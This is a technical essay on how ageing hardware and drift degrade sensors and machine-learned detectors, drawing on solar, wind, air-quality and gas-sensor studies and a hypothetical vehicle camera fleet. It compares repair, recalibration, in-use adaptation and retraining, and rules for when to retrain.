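The simplest remedy is to compare one January with the next. This year-on-year approach is the preferred way to estimate degradation in RdTools, a free software package for solar plant data, according to its documentation. In the example fleet, the seasonal term is the same on both dates, so the difference is exactly one year of wear, 0.25 points. A single pair of quarters has a standard error of 0.44 points, but averaging all such pairs over four years gives 0.25 ± 0.07 points a year. The method assumes that one January is much like the next, which would not hold in an unusually dark and wet winter.

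Comparing old and new units at the same place and time also removes the effects of weather and site. Hojeily, Covert and colleagues (*A Network Calibration Approach Improves the Accuracy and Long-Term Stability*, 2025) did this with low-cost air-quality sensors in New York, whose readings pass through a partly machine-learned calibration model. They retrieved 25 units from the field after 98 to 424 days and ran them next to official instruments. For nitrogen dioxide, units less than 300 days old had almost no average error, while most of the older ones read too high, some by about 50%. The likely cause is a filter that keeps ozone out of the sensor and should last roughly 400 days at that site.

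Their carbon monoxide results are harder to interpret because the effects of ageing and season may be mixed. Younger units read about 10% low and older ones about 10% high. The units had gone out in batches, so their ages fell into two clusters, and another comparison suggested a seasonal or temperature error, with low readings in early spring and high readings in summer. If the older batch came back in warmer months, the season could explain some of the difference. To separate the two effects, old and new units need to run side by side on the same days.

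For the example fleet, the best version of this test mounts a new camera next to a six-year-old one. Ignoring the season, the new camera misses 40 people in 2,000 encounters and the old one misses 70. If the old camera misses everyone the new one misses and 30 more, the difference is 1.5 ± 0.27 points. Two separate groups of vehicles with 2,000 encounters each would give 1.5 ± 0.52 points, because chance would affect each group differently.

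Recently serviced units can also act as controls. Solar operators can compare output before and after the panels are cleaned. One method in RdTools looks for a sawtooth pattern, in which output declines steadily and then recovers sharply after cleaning or rain. The size of the recovery shows how much of the loss was due to dirt. Similarly, the fleet's manufacturer could fit new cameras to some vehicles and compare them with vehicles of the same age that keep their old ones. It should choose the vehicles at random, since those brought to the workshop for service often have other problems.

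### A model of the whole fleet

A fleet model uses every vehicle instead of selected pairs. A simple version gives the miss rate of vehicle i at time t as

m = uᵢ + a·age + b·hours + d·date + season(t) + error

where uᵢ is the vehicle's own permanent level, and a, b and d are the effects of age, operating hours and calendar date.

Bolinger, Gorman and colleagues (2020), in *System-level performance and degradation of 21 GWDC of utility-scale PV plants*, applied a model of this kind to 411 solar plants. They called the permanent level a fixed effect. Subtracting each plant's average from its readings removes all lasting differences between plants, including unrecorded ones, and leaves only change over time. At first, output seemed to fall by 1.7% a year. The estimate dropped to 1.4% once the model included the sunshine at each plant, and to 1.3% after a correction for periods when the grid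 could not take the power. Almost a quarter of the apparent ageing therefore had other causes, and the remaining 1.3% still includes the effects of dirt and downtime.

A model can separate two causes only if they vary independently. Every vehicle in the example fleet works 500 hours a year, so age and hours rise together, and no amount of data from this fleet would show whether grit wears the lens during work or sunlight damages it while the vehicle is parked. Data from a fleet in which some vehicles work 250 hours a year and others 750 could be used to tell these causes apart.

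### Age, date and production date

A harder version of the same problem affects every fleet. A unit's age always equals the calendar date minus its production date. Demographers, who want to separate the effects of age, historical period and birth year, call this the identification problem. As *Systematic simulation of age-period-cohort analysis* (2023) sets out, one can add any number s to the yearly effects of age and production date and subtract s from the yearly effect of calendar date. The predictions do not change, because

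s·(age − date + production date) = 0

Suppose the example fleet's manufacturer keeps building the same model of vehicle for several years. Here are two explanations of its data, again ignoring the season:

| | Cameras wear | Sites get harder, newer cameras are better |
|---|---|---|
| Effect per year of age | +0.25 | 0 |
| Effect per calendar year | 0 | +0.25 |
| Effect per later production year | 0 | −0.25 |
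| Built 2020, measured 2026 | 3.50% | 3.50% |
| Built 2023, measured 2026 | 2.75% | 2.75% |
| Built 2026, measured 2026 | 2.00% | 2.00% |
| Unused 2020 camera, fitted in 2026 | 2.00% | 3.50% |

The explanations predict the same result for every vehicle in every year. Following one vehicle over time measures the combined effect of age and date. Comparing old and new vehicles on the same day measures the effect of age minus that of production date. Both comparisons give 0.25 points a year in both columns, so a manufacturer that makes both still cannot tell which explanation is correct.

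An unused camera from 2020 that has spent six years in a warehouse makes it possible to separate the effect of production date from the effect of wear, provided that storage does little harm. Keeping a few dozen unused cameras from each production year is cheap, but the manufacturer has to do it from the start.

Only the straight-line parts of the three effects get mixed up in this way. According to *Constraints in Random Effects Age-Period-Cohort Models* (2019), researchers have known since at least 1983 that departures from a straight line can be separated without an extra assumption. If wear speeds up after year eight, the bend appears at the same age in vehicles from every production year. A new rule on protective clothing produces a step on the same date in vehicles of every age.

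Without a controlled comparison, the analyst has to make an assumption about the linear trends, for instance that the production date has no effect. According to *Methodological insights in Bayesian Age-Period-Cohort analysis* (2025), a study of falling birth rates, such constraints should have a theoretical basis because they change the estimates. Software that returns a single answer relies on an assumption of this kind, even if the user hasn't noticed it. Engineers can check an assumption about production date more easily than demographers can, because they can compare new cameras from successive years on a test bench.

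An ageing estimate can depend heavily on which other factors the model includes. Hamilton and colleagues estimated that newer wind plants lose 0.17% of their output a year and older ones 0.53%. When they left each plant's wind conditions out of the model, the figure for the newer plants rose to about the level of the older ones. They also warn that their wind data may miss long-term changes in wind speed, which the model would then count as ageing.

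deSouza, Barkjohn and colleagues (2023), in *An analysis of degradation in low-cost particulate matter sensors*, report that the average error of one popular air sensor increases dramatically after 3.5 years. Their data run from January 2017 to July 2021, and few units were in use before then. Nearly all readings from units older than 3.5 years must therefore come from sensors installed in 2017 or the first days of 2018, and from the period after mid-2020. Ageing is a plausible explanation, but a poor early batch or unusual air in that final year would look much the same.

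### Diagnosis with a Bayesian network

The comparisons so far need a fleet, but Borth and colleagues have developed a diagnostic method that can also work on a single vehicle. They use a Bayesian network, a diagram of causes and effects in which each effect has a table of probabilities for every combination of its causes. Their example for a camera system includes variables for rain, fog, lens scratches, image contrast before and after digitisation, noise, the computing hardware, the contrast the detector needs, and the detection rate.

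Suppose, for example, that 10% of lenses are scratched and fog is present 30% of the time. Contrast is low 90% of the time if there is fog, a scratched lens or both, and 5% of the time otherwise. After a low contrast reading, the probability that the lens is scratched rises from 10% to 25%. If the weather turns out to be clear, it rises further to 67%. If there is fog, it returns to 10%, because fog makes low contrast equally likely whether or not the lens is scratched.

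With more variables, the network can distinguish four causes of a low detection rate:

| Contrast | Noise | Weather | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Normal | Clear | Damaged lens |
| Low | Normal | Rain or fog | Weather |
| Normal | High | Clear | Signal processing |
| Normal | Normal | Clear | Inadequate model |

The inputs can be distributions as well as single values, such as the share of frames with enough contrast. In one example, Borth and colleagues ruled out heavy rain and deep scratches and specified that the detector typically works at a contrast of 20 out of 100. The network then estimated that more than 53% of the input was too noisy. In another example, nothing in the images explained the poor detection rate. The network gave a probability of about 60% that a contrast of 25 was too low for this detector, although by design 25 should always be enough. Such a detector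 may need better images than it should, or its training data may have left out some group, such as children.

Engineers can use the same network to make forecasts. They project the diagnosed state of the lens forward with a wear formula and enter the result as a range of probable values. They then set the weather to match a chosen season and read off the expected detection rate. They can also find out in which conditions the worn camera would fail and how likely those conditions are. For example, a lens that is still good enough for July may not be good enough for a foggy November. To judge a planned repair or update, they replace the part of the network that describes the camera or the detector.

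The evidence for this is thin. Borth and colleagues measured how their detectors behaved in a driving simulator and on computer-generated street scenes. They present individual diagnoses, but do not report how often the network is right or test it on lenses that wore out in service. If real scratches affect contrast differently from simulated ones, the network's probabilities will be wrong. The network can also misdiagnose a fault if it has no variable for the cause. For example, a lens that has lost focus could leave overall contrast and noise almost normal, and the example network would then identify the model as the cause. Their full version also covers sharpness, but it will still leave out some possible causes.

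When a trend is slow, a changed world and a damaged system can explain the fleet data equally well until someone runs a controlled comparison. For such trends, Borth and colleagues are too optimistic in saying that fleet data make the two easy to tell apart.

### Misleading patterns

A fleet's average miss rate may fall because worn units leave the fleet. Suppose a fifth of the vehicles work on dusty sites and their miss rate rises by 0.5 percentage points a year, while the rate for the rest rises by 0.19. After seven years, the fleet's average miss rate is 3.75%. If the owners then scrap all the vehicles on dusty sites, the average a year later is 3.5%, although every remaining vehicle has become worse. In the data of deSouza and colleagues, about 11.5% of the sensors had stopped reporting by the end, and some of them may have been the most worn. Following the same vehicles over time prevents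 this false improvement, but the estimated wear rate still describes only the vehicles that remain. The manufacturer should also test cameras from scrapped vehicles.

Problems that follow a repair can be mistaken for wear. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body, surveyed owners whose crash-avoidance features had been repaired. IIHS's *Crash avoidance features improve safety but complicate repairs* reports that about two-thirds of those whose repair involved a new windscreen had problems with the feature afterwards. *Consumer experiences with crash avoidance feature repairs* (Cicchino, Zuby and Calvanelli, 2024) adds that when the repair followed vehicle damage, problems were especially likely if the workshop had calibrated the sensors. This may be because calibration is more common after serious damage. The survey also relies on owners' accounts.

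Small alignment errors introduced during repairs can degrade performance. I-CAR, a training organisation for the repair trade, cites a study in which a camera bracket on a replacement windscreen was one degree out and collision braking came late. For the camera described at the start, a downward tilt of one degree makes a pedestrian at 16.2 metres appear to be at 20 metres. Suppose that 5% of vehicles get a new windscreen each year, and that one in five of those windscreens has a misaligned bracket that adds 5 percentage points to the vehicle's miss rate. The fleet's average miss rate would then rise by 0.05 points a year, which is a fifth of the true wear rate, and new lenses would not fix it. Serviced vehicles are useful controls only after someone has checked their camera alignment.

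Owners also change how they use an ageing product. Hamilton and colleagues found that the output of older US wind plants dropped by 3.6% after the tenth year. Studies of European plants had found no such step. A US tax credit for each unit of electricity ends after ten years, and the researchers suspect that owners then spend less on maintenance. The estimated drop depends on when they assume plants switch off voluntarily, and is about 9% under a different assumption. Regular replacement of gearboxes may also contribute. A vehicle's use could change in a similar way when its first owner sells it to a company that works more at night. More night work alone added 1.5 points to the miss rate of the detector described at the start, as much as six years of wear in the example fleet.

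Finally, the reference can drift. NLR's *Accurate Degradation Rate Calculation with RdTools* shows a solar plant whose panels seemed to degrade quickly, probably because a poorly maintained sunlight sensor had drifted. When the fleet's manufacturer mounts a new camera next to an old one for comparison, the new camera also starts to wear on its first day. After two years on a dusty site, it has lost a percentage point, so the comparison understates the old camera's wear by that amount.

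## Choosing the correction: repair, recalibrate, adapt or retrain

Once the manufacturer in the example knows why the fleet's miss rate is rising, it can repair the hardware, correct the model's inputs or outputs, or change the model itself. More of the original safety case still applies after a smaller change. The table lists the corrections from the smallest change to the largest.

| Correction | What changes | Data needed | How it fails |
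|---|---|---|---|
| Clean or replace the part | The hardware, back towards its tested state | A diagnosis | The new part differs or sits crooked |
| Recalibrate the sensor | A few physical constants | A known target, or unlabelled readings from new and aged hardware | The damage does not fit the correction formula |
| Recalibrate the outputs | Confidence scores or ranges | Labelled field data | People the detector cannot see stay invisible |
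| Adapt in use | Part of the model, continuously | Unlabelled field data | Errors reinforce themselves |
| Retrain | All the model's parameters | Many labelled examples | New errors appear in cases that used to work |

The order of the last two rows is debatable. Retraining changes every parameter at once, but the manufacturer can test the result before release. Adaptation makes small changes that nobody tests, and over the years they may add up to a larger change than retraining makes.

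### Cleaning and replacing parts

A repair returns the hardware to roughly the state in which the manufacturer tested it, so the original test results apply again. It needs no labels or new software. Seasonal effects aside, the detector in the example fleet misses 3.5% of encounters after six years of wear. A new camera lowers this to 2%, or only to 2.6% if the windscreen causes 0.1 of the 0.25 percentage points that wear adds each year.

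Repair is only possible, however, if a supplier still makes a suitable part. Ten years after release, the original camera may be out of production, and a successor with a different image sensor produces images unlike those in the training data. The manufacturer then has to test the detector with the new camera, much as it would test a new model.

Repairs can also clash with earlier corrections. Suppose software compensates for a mount that has sagged by half a degree, and a workshop then straightens the mount. If nobody removes the compensation, the system places a pedestrian who is 20 metres away at 17.9 metres and brakes too early. Storing each correction with its part's serial number helps ensure that a new part starts without the old correction.

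### Recalibrating the sensor

The sagging mount is an ideal case for sensor recalibration. Someone measures the tilt, changes one constant in the distance formula, and the estimates are right again. The model stays the same, and recalibration can fully correct the error because the image still shows where the pedestrian's feet are.

With chemical sensors, engineers can measure a few known samples when the sensor is new and again when it has aged. Direct standardisation then fits a matrix F so that

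X_then ≈ X_now · F

where each row of X holds the readings for one sample. Multiplying later readings by F makes them resemble those of the new sensor, and the old model can continue to use them. Fonollosa, Fernandez and colleagues (2016), in *Calibration transfer and drift counteraction in chemical sensor arrays using direct standardization*, report that this can delay a full recalibration. The same method lets one unit use a model trained on another, with only a small number of shared samples.

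Vehicles in the field rarely meet known samples. Ali and colleagues estimate the correction without them, from a set of readings by new hardware and a set by aged hardware. The two sets need not show the same events. The engineers first write down a correction T_θ with physical parameters θ, such as an offset or one ageing coefficient per cell. A second network, the critic C, gives each reading a score. Training then alternates between two steps. It adjusts the critic to make the gap between the average scores of new and corrected readings as large as possible, and it adjusts θ to make that gap as small as possible:

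min over θ, max over C: E[C(x_new)] − E[C(T_θ(x_aged))]

The critic's score may change by at most one unit per unit of change in the reading. Under this limit, the largest possible gap equals the Wasserstein distance between the two sets. Of the two vehicles compared earlier, vehicle A had lost 4 points of contrast in every image, and vehicle B had lost 20 points in one image in five. If the correction adds a constant θ to every contrast, the best value for vehicle A is θ = 4, which reduces the distance to zero. For vehicle B, adding 4 would raise the distance from 4 to 6.4, so the best value is θ = 0. A distance that stays large after correction is therefore a warning that the damage has a different form from the one the engineers assumed.

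Ali and colleagues tested the method on two simulated particle detectors. In one, they shifted the middle of three layers by 0.01. The method recovered the shift with an error below 0.001 until the measurement noise approached the size of the shift. In the other, they weakened each cell of an energy detector according to how often particles had hit it. The method's typical error in the recovered coefficients was 0.0176, compared with 0.0562 from dividing each cell's average aged reading by its average new reading. For a cell at 80% of its original strength, these errors correspond to about 2% and 7% of the measured energy. The method's error grew to 0.047 when they added more random variation between cells, and it was largest for the most worn cells, where correction matters most.

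Both tests used the same kind of particles before and after the damage, but a vehicle's surroundings change. Suppose a worn lens lets through 90% of the light and winter scenes are 20% darker than the summer scenes in the reference set. The method would estimate a coefficient of 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 and attribute the whole reduction to the lens. For the example fleet, the reference set would have to come from the same season and similar sites, or the method could use only the pixels that show a fixed target. Ali and colleagues recommend the method as a complement to established calibration.

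Recalibration also cannot recover detail that the sensor no longer records. For example, a pedestrian might stand out from the background by 10 grey levels with noise of 2, making the signal five times the noise. If haze halves the difference to 5, software can double it back to 10, but this also doubles the noise to 4, so the signal remains only 2.5 times the noise.

### Recalibrating the outputs

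Output recalibration leaves the images and the model alone and corrects the stated confidence. In temperature scaling, which Chuan Guo and colleagues brought into common use for neural networks in 2017, engineers divide the model's raw score s by a constant T, the temperature, before converting it into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−s/T))

Temperature scaling divides the detector's score by a constant T, chosen to best fit a set of labelled examples. At T = 1, a score of 4 means 98% confidence. If haze has made the detector right only 88% of the time at that score, T = 2 gives the correct confidence. Fitting one constant needs few labels, but it can't correct a detector whose confidence has become too high for distant people and stayed accurate for near ones.

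Temperature scaling never changes the order of the scores, so a hidden pedestrian who scores lower than a patch of gravel will do so at every temperature. Decisions made at a 50% threshold do not change either. A vehicle that brakes at a lower threshold, such as 10%, would brake more often with T = 2, so it would miss fewer people but also stop for more shadows.

Adaptive conformal inference, which Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès introduced in 2021, applies to models that give a range of answers, for example "this pedestrian is between 12 and 14 metres away". The aim is that the true value falls outside the range in only a chosen share α of cases. After each case, the system updates its working error level:

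α_{t+1} = α_t + γ·(α − err_t)

Here err_t is 1 if the true value was outside the range and 0 otherwise. A lower α_t gives a wider range. With α = 10% and a step size γ of 0.005, each error lowers α_t by 0.45 percentage points and each success raises it by 0.05, so nine successes cancel one error.

The long-run guarantee holds for any kind of drift. After N cases, starting from α_1 = 10%, the observed error rate differs from 10% by at most 181/N. Guaranteeing a difference of at most one percentage point therefore takes 18,100 labelled cases, or more than two years of the example fleet's labels. A step size of 0.05 needs only 1,900, but then each error moves the level by 4.5 points and the ranges fluctuate widely. The guarantee also covers only the average over time, so an error rate of 15% every winter and 5% every summer would satisfy it, although the fleet's safety case needs a limit that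 holds in each season.

In the sagging mount example, the system estimates that the pedestrian is 20 metres away when the true distance is 17.9 metres, so its uncertainty range has to grow to at least ±2.1 metres to include the true distance. The vehicle can then brake safely, but its estimate is needlessly imprecise, because correcting the tilt would remove the error entirely. Temperature scaling and conformal inference can make a model's stated uncertainty better reflect its errors, but they can't restore lost information.

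### Adapting in use

Automatic adaptation changes the model itself, usually without labels. In self-training, the current model labels new data and engineers train the next model on those labels. This works badly when the data have changed a lot, because many of the labels are wrong. In *Understanding Self-Training for Gradual Domain Adaptation*, Ananya Kumar, Tengyu Ma and Percy Liang (2020) therefore applied self-training in small steps as the data changed. They tested this on a century of American school portraits, with the task of classifying the sitter's gender. A model trained on the earliest photographs was about 75% accurate on much later ones. Self-training directly on the later photographs gave 77%, and self-training forward through the years gave 84%.

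Errors can compound under this approach, even though slow wear seems well suited to it because each step is tiny. When the detector misses a faint, distant person, that person becomes a training example of an empty scene, and the next model is more likely to miss similar people. In the theory of Kumar and colleagues, the bound on the final error grows exponentially with the number of steps, and they construct a case in which the error does too. If it doubled at every step, a miss rate of 2% would reach 32% after four steps. Errors usually grow more slowly on real data, as the portraits show, but a safety case cannot rely on that bound over 60 quarters. The theory also assumes that class proportions stay stable, and on building sites they do not.

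Test-time adaptation updates the model while it works. Tent, a well-known method that Dequan Wang and colleagues published in 2021, changes only the scale and offset in the network's normalisation layers. It adjusts them to lower the entropy of the outputs, which for a yes-or-no answer with probability p is

H = −p·ln p − (1 − p)·ln(1 − p)

Entropy is 0.69 at p = 50% and only 0.06 at p = 99%, so lowering it makes the model more decisive. This often helps for a while, but a model that gives the same answer to every image with complete confidence has zero entropy. For a pedestrian detector, that answer would most likely be "nobody there", since it is correct for well over 99% of frames.

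*RDumb* (Press and colleagues, 2023) tested leading adaptation methods on a stream of 7.5 million images with slowly changing blur, noise and other damage. All but one of the methods eventually did worse than the same model without adaptation, including several designed to prevent collapse. Resetting the model to its original parameters every 1,000 steps did at least as well as the best of them. At 30 frames a second, 7.5 million images are 69 hours of driving, or about seven weeks of use in the example fleet. Collapse can therefore happen long before wear becomes noticeable.

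Recurring conditions, such as seasons, add a further difficulty. Trung-Hieu Hoang, Duc Minh Vo and Minh Do (2024) repeatedly exposed adapting models to the same sequence of conditions. Existing methods gradually got worse, even though each condition had occurred before.

More recent work on gas sensors reports better results, but over much shorter streams. *Sensor Drift Compensation via Olfactory system and Reservoir Computing* (Dong, Li and Yajima, 2026) describes a network of spiking artificial neurons that updates itself after every unlabelled measurement. In simulations of gradual drift, random drift, sensor failure and sudden change, it stayed more accurate than versions that lacked either online learning or feature adaptation. The online phase had 40 stages, each with one sample of each of five odours, so the network adapted to only 200 measurements, split equally among the odours.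 By comparison, a vehicle's camera records 200 frames in seven seconds, and nearly all of them contain no people.

### The dispute over learning in the field

Practical limits on retraining favour adapting a model in use. Dong and colleagues argue that the need to collect labelled data during operation is a severe constraint and that small devices cannot store large batches for retraining. In the example fleet, on-board adaptation would avoid uploading video of people at work. It could also fit the model to each vehicle's wear, whereas one central model has to work for lenses from both dusty quarries and clean sites.

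The main safety objection to adaptation is that it can hide a failing part. Suppose adaptation cancels four-fifths of the effect of wear, so that the miss rate rises by 0.05 percentage points a year instead of 0.25. With a threshold of 4, the CUSUM alarm described earlier then sounds after about 6.75 years instead of 2.25. By then, the average lens has passed its end-of-life condition. If a fault then forced the vehicle back to its original model, the miss rate would reach 4.3% the following winter.

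Adaptation also leaves each vehicle with a different, untested model. Measuring 10,000 models as precisely as the manufacturer now measures one would take 20 million labels a quarter instead of 2,000. Monitoring the fleet average gives little protection, because a single vehicle whose detector finds nobody raises the average miss rate by only 0.01 percentage points.

The strongest reply from supporters of adaptation is to limit what can change. If a vehicle may adjust only its camera tilt, brightness and contrast, each within a fixed range, the manufacturer can test the extremes before release. Five settings for each make 125 combinations, and the manufacturer can replay recorded encounters under all of them. It can't test thousands of freely changing network parameters this way. The limits also reduce the benefit of adaptation, because adjusting three settings can't compensate for every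 kind of scratch.

Logging the corrections partly answers the objection that adaptation hides wear. If a vehicle has to raise its contrast by 4% more each year, the log shows how its lens is wearing, and the manufacturer can order a replacement when the correction nears its limit. This works only if someone monitors the corrections as closely as the miss rate. A fixed reference target, read before any correction, provides a check that adaptation cannot affect.

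Resetting an adapted model to its original state prevents errors from building up indefinitely, but it suits changing weather better than wear. After each reset, a worn camera runs with the original model until the model adapts again, and the amount of adaptation needed grows every year.

A frozen backup model running alongside the adapted one shows how far the two have diverged and can take over if the adapted model fails. But the backup receives the same hazy images. In the example fleet, its miss rate first exceeds 4% after 6.2 years. From then on, switching to the backup in winter no longer makes the vehicle safe enough, and the vehicle would need another fallback, such as a lower speed.

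On present evidence, the objection holds for unrestricted self-training in a pedestrian detector. Such training has collapsed in long tests, and the manufacturer has too few labels to notice a collapse in one vehicle. Adapting a few bounded physical parameters is much closer to recalibrating a sensor, and the manufacturer can defend it in a safety case with ordinary tests.

### Retraining: the gas sensor case

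Gas sensors provide the best-known record of a learned component on ageing hardware. In *Chemical gas sensor drift compensation using classifier ensembles* (2012), Vergara, Vembu and colleagues exposed the same 16 metal-oxide sensors to six gases over three years under tightly controlled conditions. The UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Gas Sensor Array Drift Dataset* (2012) contains the resulting 13,910 measurements in ten batches ordered by time. Each measurement includes eight features per sensor that describe how its resistance changed, which gives a model 128 inputs.

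*Domain Adaptation Extreme Learning Machines for Drift Compensation in E-nose Systems* (Zhang and Zhang, 2015) lists the accuracy of several approaches on each batch. The first two columns show results from a support vector machine, a standard classifier.

| Batch (months) | Trained once, on batch 1 | Trained on the previous batch | Ensemble of Vergara and colleagues | With 50 labels from the new batch |
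|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (3–10) | 74% | 74% | 74% | 98% |
| 3 (11–13) | 61% | 88% | 88% | 96% |
| 4 (14–15) | 51% | 90% | 93% | 100% |
| 5 (16) | 18% | 56% | 94% | 98% |
| 6 (17–20) | 28% | 43% | 69% | 97% |
| 7 (21) | 29% | 84% | 70% | 83% |
| 8 (22–23) | 20% | 92% | 91% | 95% |
| 9 (24, 30) | 34% | 63% | 77% | 100% |
| 10 (36) | 34% | 23% | 65% | 60% |
| Average | 39% | 68% | 80% | 92% |

Within sixteen months, the model trained on batch 1 was little better than guessing, which would be right about 17% of the time with six gases. The sensors apparently still provided enough information to identify the gases, because models trained and tested within a single batch were between 98.9% and 100% accurate for each of the first nine batches, which run to month 30. The relation between reading and gas had changed, but a new model could learn it.

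Training on the newest batch alone is risky. A model trained only on batch 9 reached 23% accuracy on batch 10, lower than the model trained on the first two months of data. Batch 9 comes from months 24 and 30 and batch 10 from month 36, so even the newest training data were about six months old.

The ensemble keeps the old models. It trains one classifier f_i on each batch and combines their votes,

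h(x) = Σ β_i · f_i(x)

where the weight β_i depends on how well classifier i performs on the latest labelled batch. If two older classifiers with weights of 0.5 and 0.6 vote for ethanol and the newest, with 0.9, votes for acetone, the answer is ethanol. This helps when an old condition returns, but it assumes that the next batch will resemble the last. It also needs labels for every past batch, which by batch 10 means more than 10,000 measurements.

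Liu and Tang (2013), in *Metal Oxide Gas Sensor Drift Compensation Using a Dynamic Classifier Ensemble*, tested how a classifier ensemble performs once new labels stop arriving. They trained on the first five batches and kept the weights fixed for the next five. Accuracy was close to the best an ensemble could achieve at first, then fell steadily further below it. Their method instead fits a curve to the past changes in each classifier's best weight and extrapolates it. Accuracy still declined, but more slowly. The curve has four parameters, so fitting it requires at least four labelled batches.

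Zhang and Zhang instead combined a base model trained on old data with 50 labelled measurements from the new batch, chosen to lie far apart. The last column shows their results. The 92% average somewhat overstates how well the method works, because 50 labels are almost a third of batch 4 and a quarter of batch 5. In batch 10, where they are only 1.4%, the ensemble did better without any new labels.

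Later results suggest that much of the ensemble's advantage came from having more data. Warner, Devaraj and Miikkulainen (2020), in *Using context to make gas classifiers robust to sensor drift*, rebuilt the ensemble for the five gases present in every batch, and it averaged 76% on batches 3 to 10. A single small neural network, trained on all earlier batches together, reached 87%. Adding a component that summarised how the sensors had changed from batch to batch raised this to 88%. Ordinary retraining on all the data so far is therefore a strong baseline that a more elaborate method should have to beat.

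Drift still reduces accuracy when a model is trained on nearly all the data. *Feature Space Novelty Detection for Open-Set Recognition of Root-Pathogen Volatiles* (2026) reports that models trained on any nine of ten batches were 85% to 89% accurate on the remaining batch, compared with nearly 100% without drift. Most of these models were also trained on data collected after the test batch, which no product in the field can have.

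Landers used the same sensors to test how long a model can last without any update. A network trained on the first two batches averaged 58% accuracy across the five gases in batches 6 to 10. Penalising the network's sensitivity along the expected direction of drift raised this to 68%. One variant had a lower average loss and a similar accuracy of 66%, but it recognised acetaldehyde only 7% of the time. That model would be useless as an alarm for acetaldehyde, and someone looking only at the average would miss this.

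Dong and colleagues also compared their self-updating network with the original ensemble on these data and reported that theirs was more accurate. However, they give each method's result only for the gas on which it did best, which is weak evidence for a safety claim because safety depends on worst-case performance.

### When the benchmark rewards the drift

A related dataset shows how drift can make a model look better than it is. In 2013, Vergara and colleagues published recordings of ten gases in a wind tunnel, made over 16 months with 72 sensors. In *Drift in a popular metal oxide sensor dataset reveals limitations* (2022), Dennler, Rastogi and colleagues checked the time stamps and found that the experimenters had measured the gases in separate blocks, often weeks apart. The sensors drifted between blocks, so a model could use their resting level to infer when a recording was made, and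 therefore which gas was being measured.

A simple classifier named the gas correctly in 94.3% of recordings using only the first tenth of a second, 20 seconds before any gas entered the tunnel. Subtracting the starting level did not solve the problem, because the sensors also drifted within each recording, and this drift differed between blocks. When Dennler and colleagues then selected three gases measured close together in time and removed the sensor that drifted most, accuracy was slightly above 60%, compared with 33% for guessing. They found 18 publications that had used the data without guarding against drift.

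Their criticism concerns the wind tunnel data and doesn't invalidate the 36-month results, which come from testing models on later batches. But *Anchor PCA* (2026) points out that the 36-month batches differ greatly in size and in their mix of gases. Ammonia makes up 43% of batch 2 and 7% of batch 4, and toluene is missing from batches 3 to 5, so some of the change in accuracy comes from the mix of gases, not the sensors. The near-perfect accuracy within single batches may be too high if the experimenters measured the gases in blocks there too.

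Better data are slowly appearing. Wörner, Eimler and Pein-Hackelbusch published 700 recordings of three substances, made over twelve months with 62 sensors, in *Long-term drift behavior in metal oxide gas sensor arrays* (2025). They did so because few drift datasets exist and some lack experimental detail.

Retraining could cause the same problem in the example fleet. Suppose most of the new images with people come from building sites, where lenses are fairly clean, and most of the images without people come from dusty quarries. The detector could learn that haze means nobody is there. It would score well on a random sample of the same images but miss people in quarries. To remove this cue, the manufacturer can balance the training data so that people appear equally often at every level of haze, and add simulated haze to images both with and without people.

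## Deciding when to retrain

Retraining helps only once the new model is running in the vehicles. Each round requires labels, engineering work and tests, and some of the field evidence supporting the old model no longer applies to the new one. The manufacturer therefore needs a rule for when to start. It can retrain on fixed dates, when measured performance falls below a threshold, when a drift detector raises an alarm, or when a forecast indicates that waiting would cost more than retraining. Most research on these rules concerns software services, where a new model can be running within hours, so the results need some adaptation before they apply to a vehicle fleet.

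### Fixed schedules and drift alarms

Retraining on a fixed schedule requires choosing an interval but doesn't require a drift detector. In *Optimising Retraining Frequency for a Paediatric Emergency Department Admission Prediction Model*, Williams, Sinha and colleagues (2026) compared intervals from one week to three years for a model that predicted which patients would need a bed, using 409,307 visits to a children's hospital in Perth. Over five years of replayed records, monthly retraining was not significantly worse than weekly retraining and used a quarter of the computing.

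The right retraining interval depended heavily on the measure. Without any retraining, the model's ability to rank patients by risk declined only modestly, from 0.852 to 0.799 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, but its average error in the number of beds needed per day rose from 2.7 to 10.6. A team that watched only the ranking would have seen little reason to retrain. Retraining every two years gave a slightly smaller bed error than retraining every year, probably because of where the dates fell relative to the local COVID-19 wave in early 2022.

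Drift alarms are meant to avoid unnecessary updates, but they have to suit the data. In *Sustainable Machine Learning Retraining*, Poenaru-Olaru, Sallou and colleagues (2025) predicted disk and computing-job failures on three datasets, and retrained when a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test found that the inputs had changed. With a well-chosen test, this used up to 40% less energy than retraining on a fixed schedule. However, the version that tested all inputs never raised an alarm on one dataset, although retraining would have improved the model by at least four points. The same version was the best choice on another dataset, where two more selective versions raised so many alarms that they used more energy than daily retraining. The fleet's manufacturer cannot run such a comparison on real ageing until it has happened.

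### Weighing errors against the cost of retraining

Regol, Schwinn and colleagues (2025), in *When to retrain a machine learning model*, put the errors and the retraining into one sum. Over T periods, the total cost is

C = e·N·(α·R + Σ pe(r_t, t))

where R is the number of retrainings, N the number of predictions per period and e the cost of one error. The term pe(r_t, t) is the expected error rate in period t of the model in use, which engineers last trained in period r_t. If one retraining costs c, then α = c/(e·N), the cost of a retraining relative to that of getting every prediction in a period wrong. The best schedule is the one with the lowest C.

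An earlier paper, *Cost-Effective Retraining of Machine Learning Models* (Mahadevan and Mathioudakis, 2023), adds the retraining cost to a "staleness cost", the extra errors that come from keeping an old model. Its algorithm, CARA, uses past data to choose a threshold on current staleness, a threshold on accumulated staleness, or a fixed interval, depending on the version. On electricity price data, the version with a threshold on current staleness retrained 2.4 times on average, compared with 20 times for the adaptive-window alarm ADWIN. Its total cost was within about 8% of the best possible. The schedule with the lowest total cost can be less accurate, however, and this version's accuracy was 68%, compared with 72% for ADWIN.

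Regol and colleagues also derive a limit on how many retrainings can be worthwhile. Let L be the largest difference in error rate, on the same data, between a model and one trained a period later. Suppose a schedule already has r retrainings. One more gives a model that is at most T − r periods fresher and stays in use for at most T − r periods, so it lowers the summed error by at most L·(T − r)². When that is less than α, another retraining costs more than it saves. The resulting bound on the best number of retrainings r* is

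r* ≤ T − √(α/L)

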